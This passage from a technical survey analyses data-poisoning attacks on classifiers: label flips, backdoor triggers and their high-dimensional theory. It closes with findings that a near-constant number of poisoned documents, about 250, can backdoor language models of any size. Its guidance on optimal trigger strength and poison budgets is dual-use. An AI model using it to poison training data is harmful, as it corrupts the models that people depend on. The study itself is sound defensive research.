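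Filters instead shrink the feasible set. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at 1.18. The attack still added 25.6 points of error, compared with 31.9 without the filters. On MNIST 1–7 with $\varepsilon=10\%$, the same defence cut the rise in error from 7.7 points to 1.0. Shrinking the feasible set helped proportionally much more where the classes were already far apart.

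A learner can also try to improve the separation by using better features. Suya and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?* by training linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from existing image networks. Networks that had trained for longer gave higher Sep/SD and Sep/Size ratios and smaller rises in error, with a correlation of −0.98 between the rise and each ratio. The networks' own training data included trucks and ships. When the team removed both classes, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. They describe the results as preliminary. The approach also assumes that the attacker cannot poison the network that supplies the features.

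A dataset's average robustness can conceal groups that are much easier to attack, even when the data is well separated overall. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compares attacks on different subpopulations under a linear SVM. In a poorly separated dataset, no attack shown needed a poisoning budget above 3.5% of the training set. In a well-separated one, the budgets for four subpopulations ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

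## Attacks that change only labels

An attacker who can only relabel existing examples cannot place poison far outside the clean data, so the size of the feasible set no longer limits the attack. In a label-flip attack, the attacker picks a set $S$ of at most $k=\eta n$ training examples and reverses their labels:

$$\max_{|S|\le k} A(\hat\theta_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta_S\in\arg\min_\theta\Big\{\sum_{i\notin S}\ell\big(y_if_\theta(x_i)\big)+\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(-y_if_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)\Big\}.$$

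Choosing which labels to flip is a combinatorial problem. Each label is either flipped or not, so the attacker cannot improve an attack by small steps. The value of one flip also depends on the others, because they all change the fitted model. There are more than $10^{107}$ ways to choose 100 labels to flip from 500 examples. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) describes the SVM version as an NP-hard problem of choosing a subset.

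### Random flips

Labelling mistakes that nobody chose are much less harmful. Let $\pi(x)$ be the true probability that an example at $x$ has the label $+1$, and suppose that each label flips independently with probability $\eta<\tfrac12$. The probability of seeing $+1$ becomes $\eta+(1-2\eta)\pi(x)$, so the difference between the two class probabilities shrinks from $2\pi(x)-1$ to

$$(1-2\eta)\big(2\pi(x)-1\big).$$

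The sign does not change, so neither does the ideal boundary. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use this to show that a learner with a suitable loss, unlimited data and a flexible enough model still finds that boundary.

The argument holds only when both classes have the same flip rate. If 30% of the positive labels flip and no negative ones do, the two labels become equally likely where $\pi(x)$ is 71% instead of 50%, and the boundary moves there. Ranking examples by their probability of a positive label in the noisy data still gives the correct order, so the only difficulty is finding the right threshold, as *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out.

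With finite data, random flips can also do damage by chance. Take the ten clean points with $x=\pm1$ and $y=x$ again. Reversing $k$ labels gives a least-squares slope of

$$\hat\theta=\frac{10-2k}{10}=1-0.2k .$$

Flipping five of the ten labels reduces the slope to zero, and flipping six reverses the predictions, whereas a single injected point could reverse them if it were far enough away. At $\eta=30\%$, six or more labels flip about 5% of the time. With 100 such points, more than half flip about once in 100,000 trials.

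Squared loss has another advantage here. The least-squares solution is linear in the labels, so random flips multiply the expected weights by $1-2\eta$ without changing their direction. With hinge loss, random flips can change the direction. Suppose that every clean example has the label $+1$, with half of them at $(1,-1)$, a quarter at $(1,5)$ and a quarter at $(20,0)$, and that the model has no bias term or penalty. The weights $(1,0)$ fit the clean data with zero loss. If 10% of the labels flip at each location, the average loss of those weights rises to 0.675, mostly because of the flipped examples at $(20,0)$. Minimizing the average loss now gives the weights $(0.05,\,0.19)$, which have a loss of 0.656 but misclassify half of the clean data.

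This is a variant of an example by Long and Servedio, who proved in 2010 that random flips at any nonzero rate can make classifiers trained with a broad family of convex losses, including logistic loss, no better than guessing on some separable dataset. Flips can do less harm on real data. On a housing dataset, van Rooyen and colleagues found that an SVM's error rose only from 5% to 6% at $\eta=20\%$, although it reached 14% at $\eta=40\%$.

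They also prove that strong regularisation protects an SVM from random label flips. When $\lambda$ is at least the squared length of the longest feature vector, the weights are proportional to the average of $yx$, which random flips only rescale. That classifier labels every clean point in the example correctly. Strong regularisation does not give the same protection against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, because flipping the label of a long feature vector changes the average more than flipping that of a short one.

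### Chosen flips

In the ten-point example, every flip has the same effect, so it doesn't matter which labels an attacker chooses. If one point on each side is moved out to $x=\pm5$ and keeps its label of $\pm1$, the slope is $18/58$. Flipping the labels of those two points changes the slope to $-2/58$ and makes every prediction wrong, while flipping the other eight lowers it only to $2/58$ and every prediction stays right. The two distant points have a leverage of 0.43 each, compared with 0.02 for each of the others.

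The best choice also depends on the loss. Suppose the clean points lie at $-5,\dots,-1$ and $1,\dots,5$, again labeled by the sign of $x$, and the learner fits a slope and a bias with no penalty. The table gives the number of clean points the model then misclassifies.

| Labels reversed | Learner minimises mistakes | Hinge loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
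| −5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that could minimise mistakes directly would be vulnerable to flips near the boundary, because moving the threshold past them fits every label, but it would leave distant flips misclassified. The surrogate losses penalise distant mistakes heavily, so the flips at 4 and 5 do more damage than flips near the boundary. Under squared loss, a random pair of flips causes about 0.9 mistakes on average. Flips at opposite ends cancel, so an attacker needs flips that push the boundary in the same direction.

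Xiao and colleagues built four heuristics to find such combinations for SVMs:

- One alternates between fitting a new classifier and choosing the flips that this classifier fits much better than the original one does.
- Another treats labels as continuous numbers, follows the gradient as in the ascent loop, and converts the largest changes into flips.
- Another generates many candidate sets and keeps the one that seems to tilt the boundary most.
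- The last grows groups of flips that raise the error together. It was often the strongest but also much slower.

They tested the attacks on five datasets with 500 training examples each, assuming that the attacker knew the training data and the learner. At $\eta=20\%$, they report errors of almost 50% for these attacks, while flipping labels at random, nearest the boundary or farthest from it barely produced 30%. Flipping the farthest labels worked fairly well against linear SVMs, which is consistent with the hinge column, but poorly against SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, whose curved boundary can bend around a distant flipped point without changing much elsewhere. Well-chosen flips can still bend that boundary in harmful ways. In a two-feature test with 200 training examples, 20 flips raised the error of a Gaussian-kernel SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%.

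### The fewest flips that change one prediction

A targeted attacker may need far fewer flips. For least squares, the smallest number is easy to find. The score at a test point $x_t$ is $\sum_i a_iy_i$, where $a_i=x_t^\top A^{-1}x_i$ does not depend on the labels. If the score is positive, flipping label $i$ lowers it by $2a_iy_i$, so the attacker flips labels in decreasing order of $a_iy_i$ until the score changes sign.

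The same applies to kernel regression. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this link to compute the exact number in polynomial time for infinitely wide neural networks trained with a regression loss. An earlier exact method, for wide networks that behave like SVMs, is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

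In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) apply the sorting idea to logistic regression, using influence functions to estimate the effect of each flip. Depending on the dataset, the method proposed a set of labels to flip for 61% to 100% of test points, and retraining on the new labels changed the prediction for 39% to 87% of them. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always flip a prediction. They also found that as the share of randomly flipped labels rose to 30%, the model's accuracy hardly changed, but it became easier to attack because fewer further changes were needed to flip a prediction.

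Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the loss. They define robustness $r$ as the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives $x_t$ the label $y_{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker wants. This is the same as

$$r=\min_{\theta:\ \operatorname{sign}f_\theta(x_t)=y_{\text{adv}}}\ \big|\{i:\operatorname{sign}f_\theta(x_i)\ne y_i\}\big| ,$$

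the fewest mistakes on the clean labels by any linear classifier that gets the target "right" from the attacker's point of view.

Deciding whether $r$ is below a given number is NP-complete. Checking a proposed classifier is easy, since it only requires counting mistakes. To show that finding one is hard, Gupta and colleagues translate the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. For a graph with $n$ vertices, they use $n+1$ features:

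1. Vertex $i$ becomes a training point with a 1 in feature $i$ and the label $-1$.
2. The edge between $i$ and $j$ becomes a training point with a 1 in features $i$, $j$ and $n+1$, and the label $+1$.
3. The test point has a 1 only in feature $n+1$, and the attacker wants the label $-1$.

With no bias, the attacker's goal requires $w_{n+1}<0$. If both ends of an edge keep their labels, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are also negative, so the edge's score $w_i+w_j+w_{n+1}$ is negative and contradicts its label. For every edge, the attacker must therefore flip the label of the edge or of at least one of its ends. Replacing an edge flip with a flip of one of its ends never increases the number of flips. Conversely, flipping the vertices of any cover is enough, because weights of 3 on those vertices and $-1$ on every other feature then fit all the labels and meet the attacker's goal. The minimum number of flips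 thus equals the size of the smallest cover, which is two for a triangle.

The printed proof allows a bias, which makes this step fail. In the triangle, weights of 1 on every feature and a bias of $-2$ fit all the labels and the target with no flips. Adding $n+1$ copies of the origin with the label $+1$ repairs the argument, because flipping them all would take more flips than any cover requires, and leaving any of them unflipped prevents a negative bias.

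Computing $r$ exactly is infeasible for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, find the exact minimum for each with an integer-programming solver, and add the results. The best classifier for the whole set cannot go below any part's minimum on that part, so the sum never exceeds $r$. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count its mistakes on the original data. The table gives averages over test points for six of their 15 datasets. The last column is the share of targets that received the attacker's label after retraining on the changed labels.

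| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 (2.9%) | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
| Pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 98% |
| Film reviews, word counts | 6,920 | 1.0 | 1,758 (25.4%) | 99% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 (31.7%) | 93% |

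The gap between the bounds is wide. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound is below one label, which gives almost no information.

Even if $r$ were known exactly, a real attack could need fewer flips. This is because $r$ counts every label that the attacker would have to change just to make the classes separable, which can be a large share of the labels when the classes overlap. On the film reviews, the method of Yang and colleagues, which uses knowledge of the learner, proposed 67 flips on average and succeeded for 61% of targets. A learner also need not fit every label. In the example with points at $\pm1,\dots,\pm5$, giving a test point at 4.5 the label $-1$ has $r=4$, but reversing the labels at 4 and 5 is enough against hinge loss. A lower bound on $r$ therefore does not guarantee that an SVM is safe.

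The count can also be too low, because the learner may not pick a suitable classifier even when one exists. This probably explains the low success rates on the digits and census data, where the upper bounds are small.

### Random flips and backdoors on two image datasets

Khan and Abusaqer compared label flips with backdoors in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. Each dataset had ten classes, 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. For the label attack, they gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they added a white 3 × 3 pixel square to the bottom-right corner of some images and relabelled them as class 0. The table gives test errors on clean images, with label flips at poisoned shares $\eta$ of 5%, 10% and 20%. The last two columns describe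 the backdoor at 5%, where success is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to class 0 when they contain the square.

| Data and model | Clean | Flips, 5% | Flips, 10% | Flips, 20% | Backdoor error | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 9.95% | 12.35% | 14.10% | 17.00% | 9.90% | 98.6% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 16.00% | 18.75% | 19.55% | 20.95% | 16.70% | 99.6% |
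| MNIST, random forest | 5.25% | 5.80% | 5.60% | 6.00% | 5.20% | 100% |
| Fashion, logistic regression | 17.05% | 18.95% | 20.25% | 22.05% | 17.70% | 96.7% |
| Fashion, linear SVM | 23.35% | 28.50% | 29.95% | 29.35% | 23.85% | 99.3% |
| Fashion, random forest | 15.45% | 16.15% | 16.05% | 15.65% | 15.45% | 99.2% |

Random flips clearly hurt the two linear models, but in all but one case the error rose by less than the share of labels flipped. The random forest, which averages the votes of 100 decision trees, barely changed. Even at 20%, the backdoor raised the clean error by at most 3.3 points, and its success rate stayed above 98%.

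The benchmark is too small to support fine comparisons. Each figure comes from a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is as large as most of the changes in the random forest's error, and chance may also explain why the SVM's error on Fashion-MNIST falls when the flip rate rises from 10% to 20%. The size of the damage is also specific to this setup. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), uniformly random flips among ten classes remove all information from the labels only at a flip rate of 90%, so the ideal boundaries do not move at 20%. The extra errors must come from the limited data and the restrictions of the models and their losses, and more training images might remove many of them.

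The forest's stability under random label flips does not show that it would withstand flips chosen by an attacker, and Khan and Abusaqer caution that it may not be robust in other settings. The backdoor result is more likely to hold for similar triggers, since it held for every model and dataset they tried, but their trigger, a bright square in a corner that is normally black, is an easy pattern to learn.

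Their conclusion that label flipping shows up in ordinary accuracy figures while backdoors stay hidden holds for their random flips, but not for label attacks in general. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training set, made a vehicle classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were only about 3% of the training examples, so even a complete failure on them could barely affect overall accuracy.

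Changing labels alone can install a backdoor. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes FLIP, an attack that searches for labels to make a model trained on clean images follow the same training path as a backdoored one, then rounds them to ordinary flips. The trigger never appears in the victim's training data. In one run meant to make the model classify trucks as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips fell on images of trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer". A defender who checked only trucks relabelled as deer would have missed at least 291 flips.

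## Backdoor triggers and the amount of poison in high dimensions

FLIP is unusual in keeping the trigger out of the training data. In the standard backdoor attack, the learner trains on examples that carry both the trigger and a wrong label. The simplest mathematical version treats the trigger as a fixed unit vector $v$, such as a pattern of bright pixels, scaled by a strength $\alpha$. The attacker picks $\eta n$ of the $n$ training examples, choosing only ones labeled $-1$, and replaces each $(x,-1)$ with $(x+\alpha v,\,+1)$. After deployment, the attacker adds $\alpha_{\text{test}}v$ to an input from class $-1$ to make the model label it $+1$.

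Clean error is the test error on inputs without the trigger. Attack success is the share of triggered inputs from class $-1$ that the model labels $+1$. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $C$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no bias,

$$\text{clean error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu}{s}\right),\qquad \text{attack success}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,w^\top v-w^\top\mu}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{w^\top C w}.$$

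Here $s$ is the spread of the scores within a class. Clean error depends mainly on $w^\top\mu$, the weights' component along the class mean, while the trigger's effect depends on $w^\top v$. Both can be large in the same model, so a backdoor can succeed without noticeably raising the clean error.

### A rank-one change to the data

Least squares shows how the trigger gets into the weights. Put the $n$ inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and let $u$ be a vector with a 1 for every poisoned example and a 0 for every other. The poisoned data matrix is

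$$Z=X+\alpha\,v\,u^\top .$$

The attacker may alter thousands of examples, but every altered column moves in the same direction, so the change has rank one.

Now suppose that the clean features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, that they carry no information about the labels, and that there are far more examples than features. The average of $zz^\top$ over the poisoned data is then $I+\eta\alpha^2vv^\top$. The average of each input times its label is $\eta\alpha v$, because only the poisoned examples have anything in common with their labels. Without a penalty, the fitted weights are

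$$w=\big(I+\eta\alpha^2vv^\top\big)^{-1}\eta\alpha v=\frac{\eta\alpha}{1+\eta\alpha^2}\,v .$$

They point exactly along the trigger. The average response to a trigger of the same strength is $\eta\alpha^2/(1+\eta\alpha^2)$. With $\eta=1\%$, it is 0.2 for $\alpha=5$ and 0.9 for $\alpha=30$, and it approaches the target label of 1 as the trigger gets stronger.

### When the features are as numerous as the examples

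The calculation above assumes that averages over the data have converged to their true values, which happens when $n$ grows and the number of features $d$ stays fixed. But even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, and a training set may contain only a few times that many photographs. The high-dimensional, or proportional, limit models this case by letting $d$ and $n$ grow together while their ratio $\kappa=d/n$ stays fixed.

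In this limit, the sample covariance matrix does not converge to the true covariance matrix. Uncorrelated features of variance 1 have true eigenvalues of 1, but with $\kappa=0.25$ the sample eigenvalues spread between 0.25 and 2.25, however large the dataset. Least squares divides by these eigenvalues, so the fitted weights stay noisy.

Exact predictions are still possible because quantities such as $w^\top v$ and the length of $w$ combine many small random contributions, so they fluctuate less as $d$ and $n$ grow. They converge to limits that depend on $\kappa$, $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ but not on the particular examples drawn. Random matrix theory gives these limits for clean data. Because the poison has low rank, the Woodbury identity, an extension of the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives the poisoned inverse from the clean one and a small matrix whose entries also converge.

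Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, carried out this calculation for ridge regression. They assume independent, normally distributed features, labels that have nothing to do with the features, and a trigger of the same strength in training and at test time. The response to a triggered input then follows a normal distribution. When the penalty is negligible and $\kappa<1$, its mean and variance are

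$$\text{mean}=\frac{\eta\alpha^2}{1+\eta\alpha^2},\qquad
s^2=\left(\frac{\eta\alpha}{1+\eta\alpha^2}\right)^{2}+\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\left(1-\frac{\eta^2\alpha^2}{1+\eta\alpha^2}\right).$$

The mean is the same as with ample data, but the variance has a second term, which comes from the noise in the fitted weights. Attack success is $\Phi(\text{mean}/s)$, which is 50% without poison because the labels are random.

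The published formula for the mean gives a value twice as large, which appears to be a mistake. The proof drops a sum over the original labels on the grounds that the two classes are balanced, but every poisoned example came from class $-1$, so the sum is not zero. The published formula also allows the mean response to approach 2, which is impossible for a least-squares fit to labels of $+1$. The variance formula does not have this problem.

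Attack success depends strongly on the amount of data, even when the poisoned share stays the same. With $\eta=1\%$ and $\alpha=5$, the corrected formula predicts a success rate of 58% for $\kappa=0.5$, 72% for $\kappa=0.1$ and 95% for $\kappa=0.013$, which is roughly the ratio for the full MNIST training set. More clean data make the backdoor more reliable here because they reduce the noise that would otherwise hide the response to the trigger.

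A penalty lowers both the response and the noise, so it can raise or lower attack success. Granziol and Flynn report that at $\kappa\approx0.013$ and $\eta\approx1\%$, a stronger penalty tends to raise it. For $\alpha=5$, success is 95.0% with no penalty and 97.8% with a very strong one, which makes the weights proportional to the average of $yx$, as in a heavily penalised SVM. Koh and colleagues also found in experiments on spam data that stronger penalties helped the attacker, although their attacks had a different goal.

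### How well the linear formula describes real classifiers

On MNIST, Granziol and Flynn put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and relabelled them as 0. The error of a softmax regression, the many-class form of logistic regression, on clean images rose only from 11.8% to 12.3%. When the cross was added to images that both the clean and the poisoned model had classified correctly, the poisoned model classified 79.8% of them as 0.

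They also looked for the trigger in the trained model. For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input is proportional to $ww^\top$, so its main eigenvector should look like the trigger. In the softmax regression on MNIST, the altered patch was clearly visible in that eigenvector. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the signal disappeared at shares of poisoned data that still produced a working backdoor. A defender who relied on this signal could therefore miss a successful attack.

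The formula predicts that attack success rises in proportion to $\eta$ at first and then levels off. The 110-layer network shows the levelling off:

| Poisoned share | Attack success, learning rate 0.01 | Attack success, learning rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 77.2% |
| 0.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| 1% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| 3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 98.9% | 99.3% |

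The start of the curve fits the theory less well. At the lower learning rate, tripling the poison from 0.1% to 0.3% multiplied the success rate by about 30, which looks more like a threshold than a straight line. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed the success rate by 75 percentage points at the smallest share of poison. The theory has no equivalent of the learning rate, because ridge regression has a single solution regardless of how the learner reaches it. At either learning rate, clean error varied by less than a percentage point for poison shares up to 10%.

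The theory cannot predict clean error because its features contain no information about the labels. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) extends the approach to kernel regression, as a model of very wide neural networks. A different extension adds the class signal.

### Why a stronger trigger can weaken the attack

An attacker can usually make the trigger as strong as they like in the training data but not at test time. A sticker on a road sign, for example, has to stay small. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ fixed and varies only the training strength $\alpha$. The clean data are the two normal classes with means $\pm\mu$ and any shared covariance matrix. The learner minimises a convex loss with a quadratic penalty, and $d/n$ tends to $\kappa$.

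They find that the weight along the trigger, $w^\top v$, stops increasing at a finite strength and then falls. For squared loss, its limit has the form

$$w^\top v=\frac{a\,\alpha}{b+c\,\alpha^2},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and do not depend on $\alpha$. The peak is at $\alpha=\sqrt{b/c}$. If the class means are both zero, the covariance is the identity and the penalty is negligible, this is the corrected formula from ridge regression, $\eta\alpha/(1+\eta\alpha^2)$, and the peak is at $1/\sqrt\eta$. An attacker with 5% of the data should then use a strength of about 4.5, and one with 0.1% a strength of about 32.

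The decline occurs because the learner only has to fit the poisoned labels. A weight of $1/\alpha$ is enough to give a trigger of strength $\alpha$ a score of 1, so a weaker trigger at test time scores only $\alpha_{\text{test}}/\alpha$. This effect does not appear in the ridge regression of Granziol and Flynn because the test trigger there grows along with the training trigger.

The same thing happens with logistic loss. Once the model classifies the poisoned examples with a large margin, their gradients almost vanish and they stop pushing the weights towards the trigger. Flynn and colleagues prove that $w^\top v$ then decays at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$. Their proofs assume that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the class means, even after multiplication by the covariance matrix. This is reasonable for a random direction or a small patch, since unrelated directions in a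 high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but it excludes triggers built from features of the target class.

The table works through their squared-loss formulas for uncorrelated features of variance 1, $\lVert\mu\rVert_2=2$, $\eta=5\%$, $\alpha_{\text{test}}=5$ and a negligible penalty.

| Training strength $\alpha$ | $w^\top v$ | Success, ample data | Clean error, ample data | Success, $\kappa=0.5$ | Clean error, $\kappa=0.5$ |
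|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20% | 2.6% | 33% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 65% | 3.6% | 59% | 14.1% |
| 4.6 | 0.20 | 70% | 3.8% | 63% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 46% | 3.1% | 48% | 10.8% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 11% | 2.4% | 20% | 9.4% |

An attacker who trained with a strength of 30, hoping for a more robust backdoor, would do worse than one who trained with a strength of 1.

Flynn and colleagues also say that clean accuracy increases with the strength of the training trigger. In the example, this is true for $\kappa=0.5$ but not with ample data, where the clean error rises at first. For squared loss, they prove that $w^\top\mu$, the weights' component along the class mean, increases with trigger strength. When the trigger is weak, the poisoned examples look like mislabelled members of class $-1$, and fitting them reduces $w^\top\mu$. A strong trigger gives the learner another way to fit them, so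 $w^\top\mu$ falls less.

With ample data, the spread of the scores grows in proportion to $w^\top\mu$, so a larger $w^\top\mu$ alone does not reduce the error. In high dimensions, the spread also includes noise from the fitted weights, which does not grow with $w^\top\mu$, so a larger $w^\top\mu$ does reduce the error. A steady rise in clean accuracy then depends on the trigger adding little to the spread. On CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with $\kappa\approx0.32$, noise from the fitted weights accounted for 20% of the variance of the scores and the trigger for less than 0.5%.

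For general convex losses with ample data, they prove that the weights return to those of a model trained without the poisoned examples as $\alpha$ grows. They also show that $w^\top\mu$ ends higher than it began, under an extra condition on $\mu$, and that a gradient step from the unpoisoned weights would lower it. They do not prove that $w^\top\mu$ rises throughout.

For squared loss, at any given training strength, a trigger gains the most weight when it points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. The rank-one update for a single injected point led to the same conclusion. More variation in the clean data along the trigger lowers the peak and moves it to a greater strength.

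To test the theory, Flynn and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the aeroplanes and cars, with $\eta=5\%$ and $\alpha_{\text{test}}=0.5$, and on artificial normal data with the same means and covariance. The results on both datasets followed the theoretical curves closely. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with a trigger of 2 × 2 pixels in the corner, and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the trigger strength used in training increased, clean accuracy again rose, while attack success peaked and then fell. Triggers along directions of low variance worked best. The theory gives no numerical prediction for this network, so the agreement is only in the shape of the curves. All these tests use a single pair of classes and a single proportion of poisoned data.

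### How clean damage grows with the poisoned share

In smooth models, a little poison should be almost harmless to clean performance. Suppose that the learner's average loss is smooth, that the clean model sits at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and that a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from a fixed poison distribution. The parameters then move by an amount proportional to $\eta$. Because the slope of the clean loss is zero at the minimum, that loss rises in proportion to $\eta^2$, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

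Language models do not follow this rule, according to Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They trained models in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models, on text in which they had corrupted a share $\eta$ of the tokens (words or word fragments). For each model, they trained another on uncorrupted text, with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity due to corruption roughly followed a power law, $C\eta^a$. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

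To see where such an exponent could come from, they solved a regression model that adds rare examples carrying a lot of information and a learner that limits the influence of any one example.

1. Each of the $n$ examples involves only one of the $d$ features, chosen at random.
2. A clean example has a random size $U$, and the probability that $U$ exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$. A smaller $q$ means more very large examples.
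3. The learner truncates each example's contribution to the fit at a level $\tau$.
4. A poisoned example has an ordinary size, but its response is too high by an amount proportional to $\tau$.

Raising $\tau$ preserves more of the information in large clean examples but also lets the poison do more harm. The learner picks the $\tau$ that minimizes the total damage, measured as the rise in average squared error on clean data.

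**High-dimensional regime.** When $\kappa=d/n$ is fixed, each feature appears in only a handful of clean examples. One poisoned example can dominate its feature and cause an error of order $\tau$, so the squared error there is of order $\tau^2$. The share $\eta$ determines how many features have this problem. Up to constants, the damage is

$$\tau^{-q}+\eta\,\tau^2 ,$$

where the first term is the cost of truncation. The two terms balance at $\tau=\eta^{-1/(q+2)}$, which gives damage of order $\eta^{\,q/(q+2)}$.

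**Ample-data regime.** When $n$ is much larger than $d$, every feature appears in many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts every weight slightly, by an amount of order $\eta\tau$, and the damage is of order

$$\big(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\eta\,\tau\big)^2 .$$

The best truncation level is now $\eta^{-1/q}$, and the damage is of order $\eta^{\,2-2/q}$.

For $q=2$, the exponent is 1 with ample data and $1/2$ in high dimensions. Reducing the poison by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the damage by a factor of 100 with ample data but only by a factor of 10 in high dimensions. In the smooth case, it would reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000. The high-dimensional exponent is smaller than the ample-data exponent whenever $q$ exceeds about 1.24, so small amounts of poison are then relatively more harmful in high dimensions.

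The simulations of Halder and colleagues agree with both formulas for $q$ between 1.5 and 4. At $q=2$, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to $1/2$ as $\kappa$ increased. However, the exponents depend on the learner's choice of $\tau$, and a learner would have to know $\eta$ to pick the best one. The poison also follows a fixed recipe instead of being the worst that an attacker could do. Finally, the exponents describe squared error in a regression, which, like a classifier's surrogate loss, need not rise and fall with the number of mistakes.

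The link from this model to language models is looser. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like truncation, because the model quickly learns the directions in which the loss curves sharply but does not finish learning the flat ones. In those flat directions, longer training lets the model learn more from the clean text but also lets the poison build up. Balancing the two effects gives a fractional exponent if flat directions are common enough. They found evidence of many flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters.

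Their argument also assumes that training stops at about the time the two effects balance, which depends on $\eta$ and isn't something anyone controls directly. Halder and colleagues call the connection a modelling hypothesis. They expect the exponent to start near 1 in every model, then rise towards a value between 1 and 2 in larger models and fall towards 0 in smaller ones. Because these regimes differ so much, a law fitted to one model over a range of large shares is a poor guide to the effect of a much smaller share on another model.

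### A fixed number or a fixed share

All the formulas so far measure poison as a share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this is the wrong measure for backdoors in language models, because the number of poisoned documents needed, as few as the 250 mentioned earlier, stayed nearly the same across models and datasets of very different sizes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the amount of text that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for its size, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

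The same number of poisoned documents made up a share about 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest. Model size and dataset size grew together in these runs, so larger models might have made up for the dilution by learning more from each document. Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and where the poison appeared in the training run. They report the same pattern when an attacker poisons fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

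This result is consistent with the power law for perplexity. Souly and colleagues measure whether a trigger works, while Halder and colleagues measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, which is why they use larger poisoned shares. Under a power law with a positive exponent, the damage to clean perplexity from a fixed number of poisoned documents shrinks as the dataset grows. A backdoor can therefore keep working while its effect on overall quality becomes too small to detect.

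The linear theory of backdoors measures attack success, so it is the closer comparison. Its prediction depends on whether the labels are random. In the model of Flynn and colleagues, the largest weight that an attacker can give the trigger is proportional to $\sqrt\eta$ when $\eta$ is small. The trigger has to outweigh the class signal, which does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data, and a fixed number of poisoned examples eventually stops working. If the labels are random, as in the model of Granziol and Flynn, the trigger only has to stand out from the noise. For small shares, the number of poisoned examples needed is then roughly proportional to $\sqrt{nd}/\alpha^2$, so quadrupling the dataset doubles the number needed and halves the share.

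Both results assume that the clean data vary along the trigger. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the clean data in that direction, and suppose that the learner minimises the sum of the squared errors plus $\Lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. With $k$ poisoned examples, random labels and ample data, the average response to the trigger is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2k}{\Lambda+n\nu+\alpha^2k}.$$

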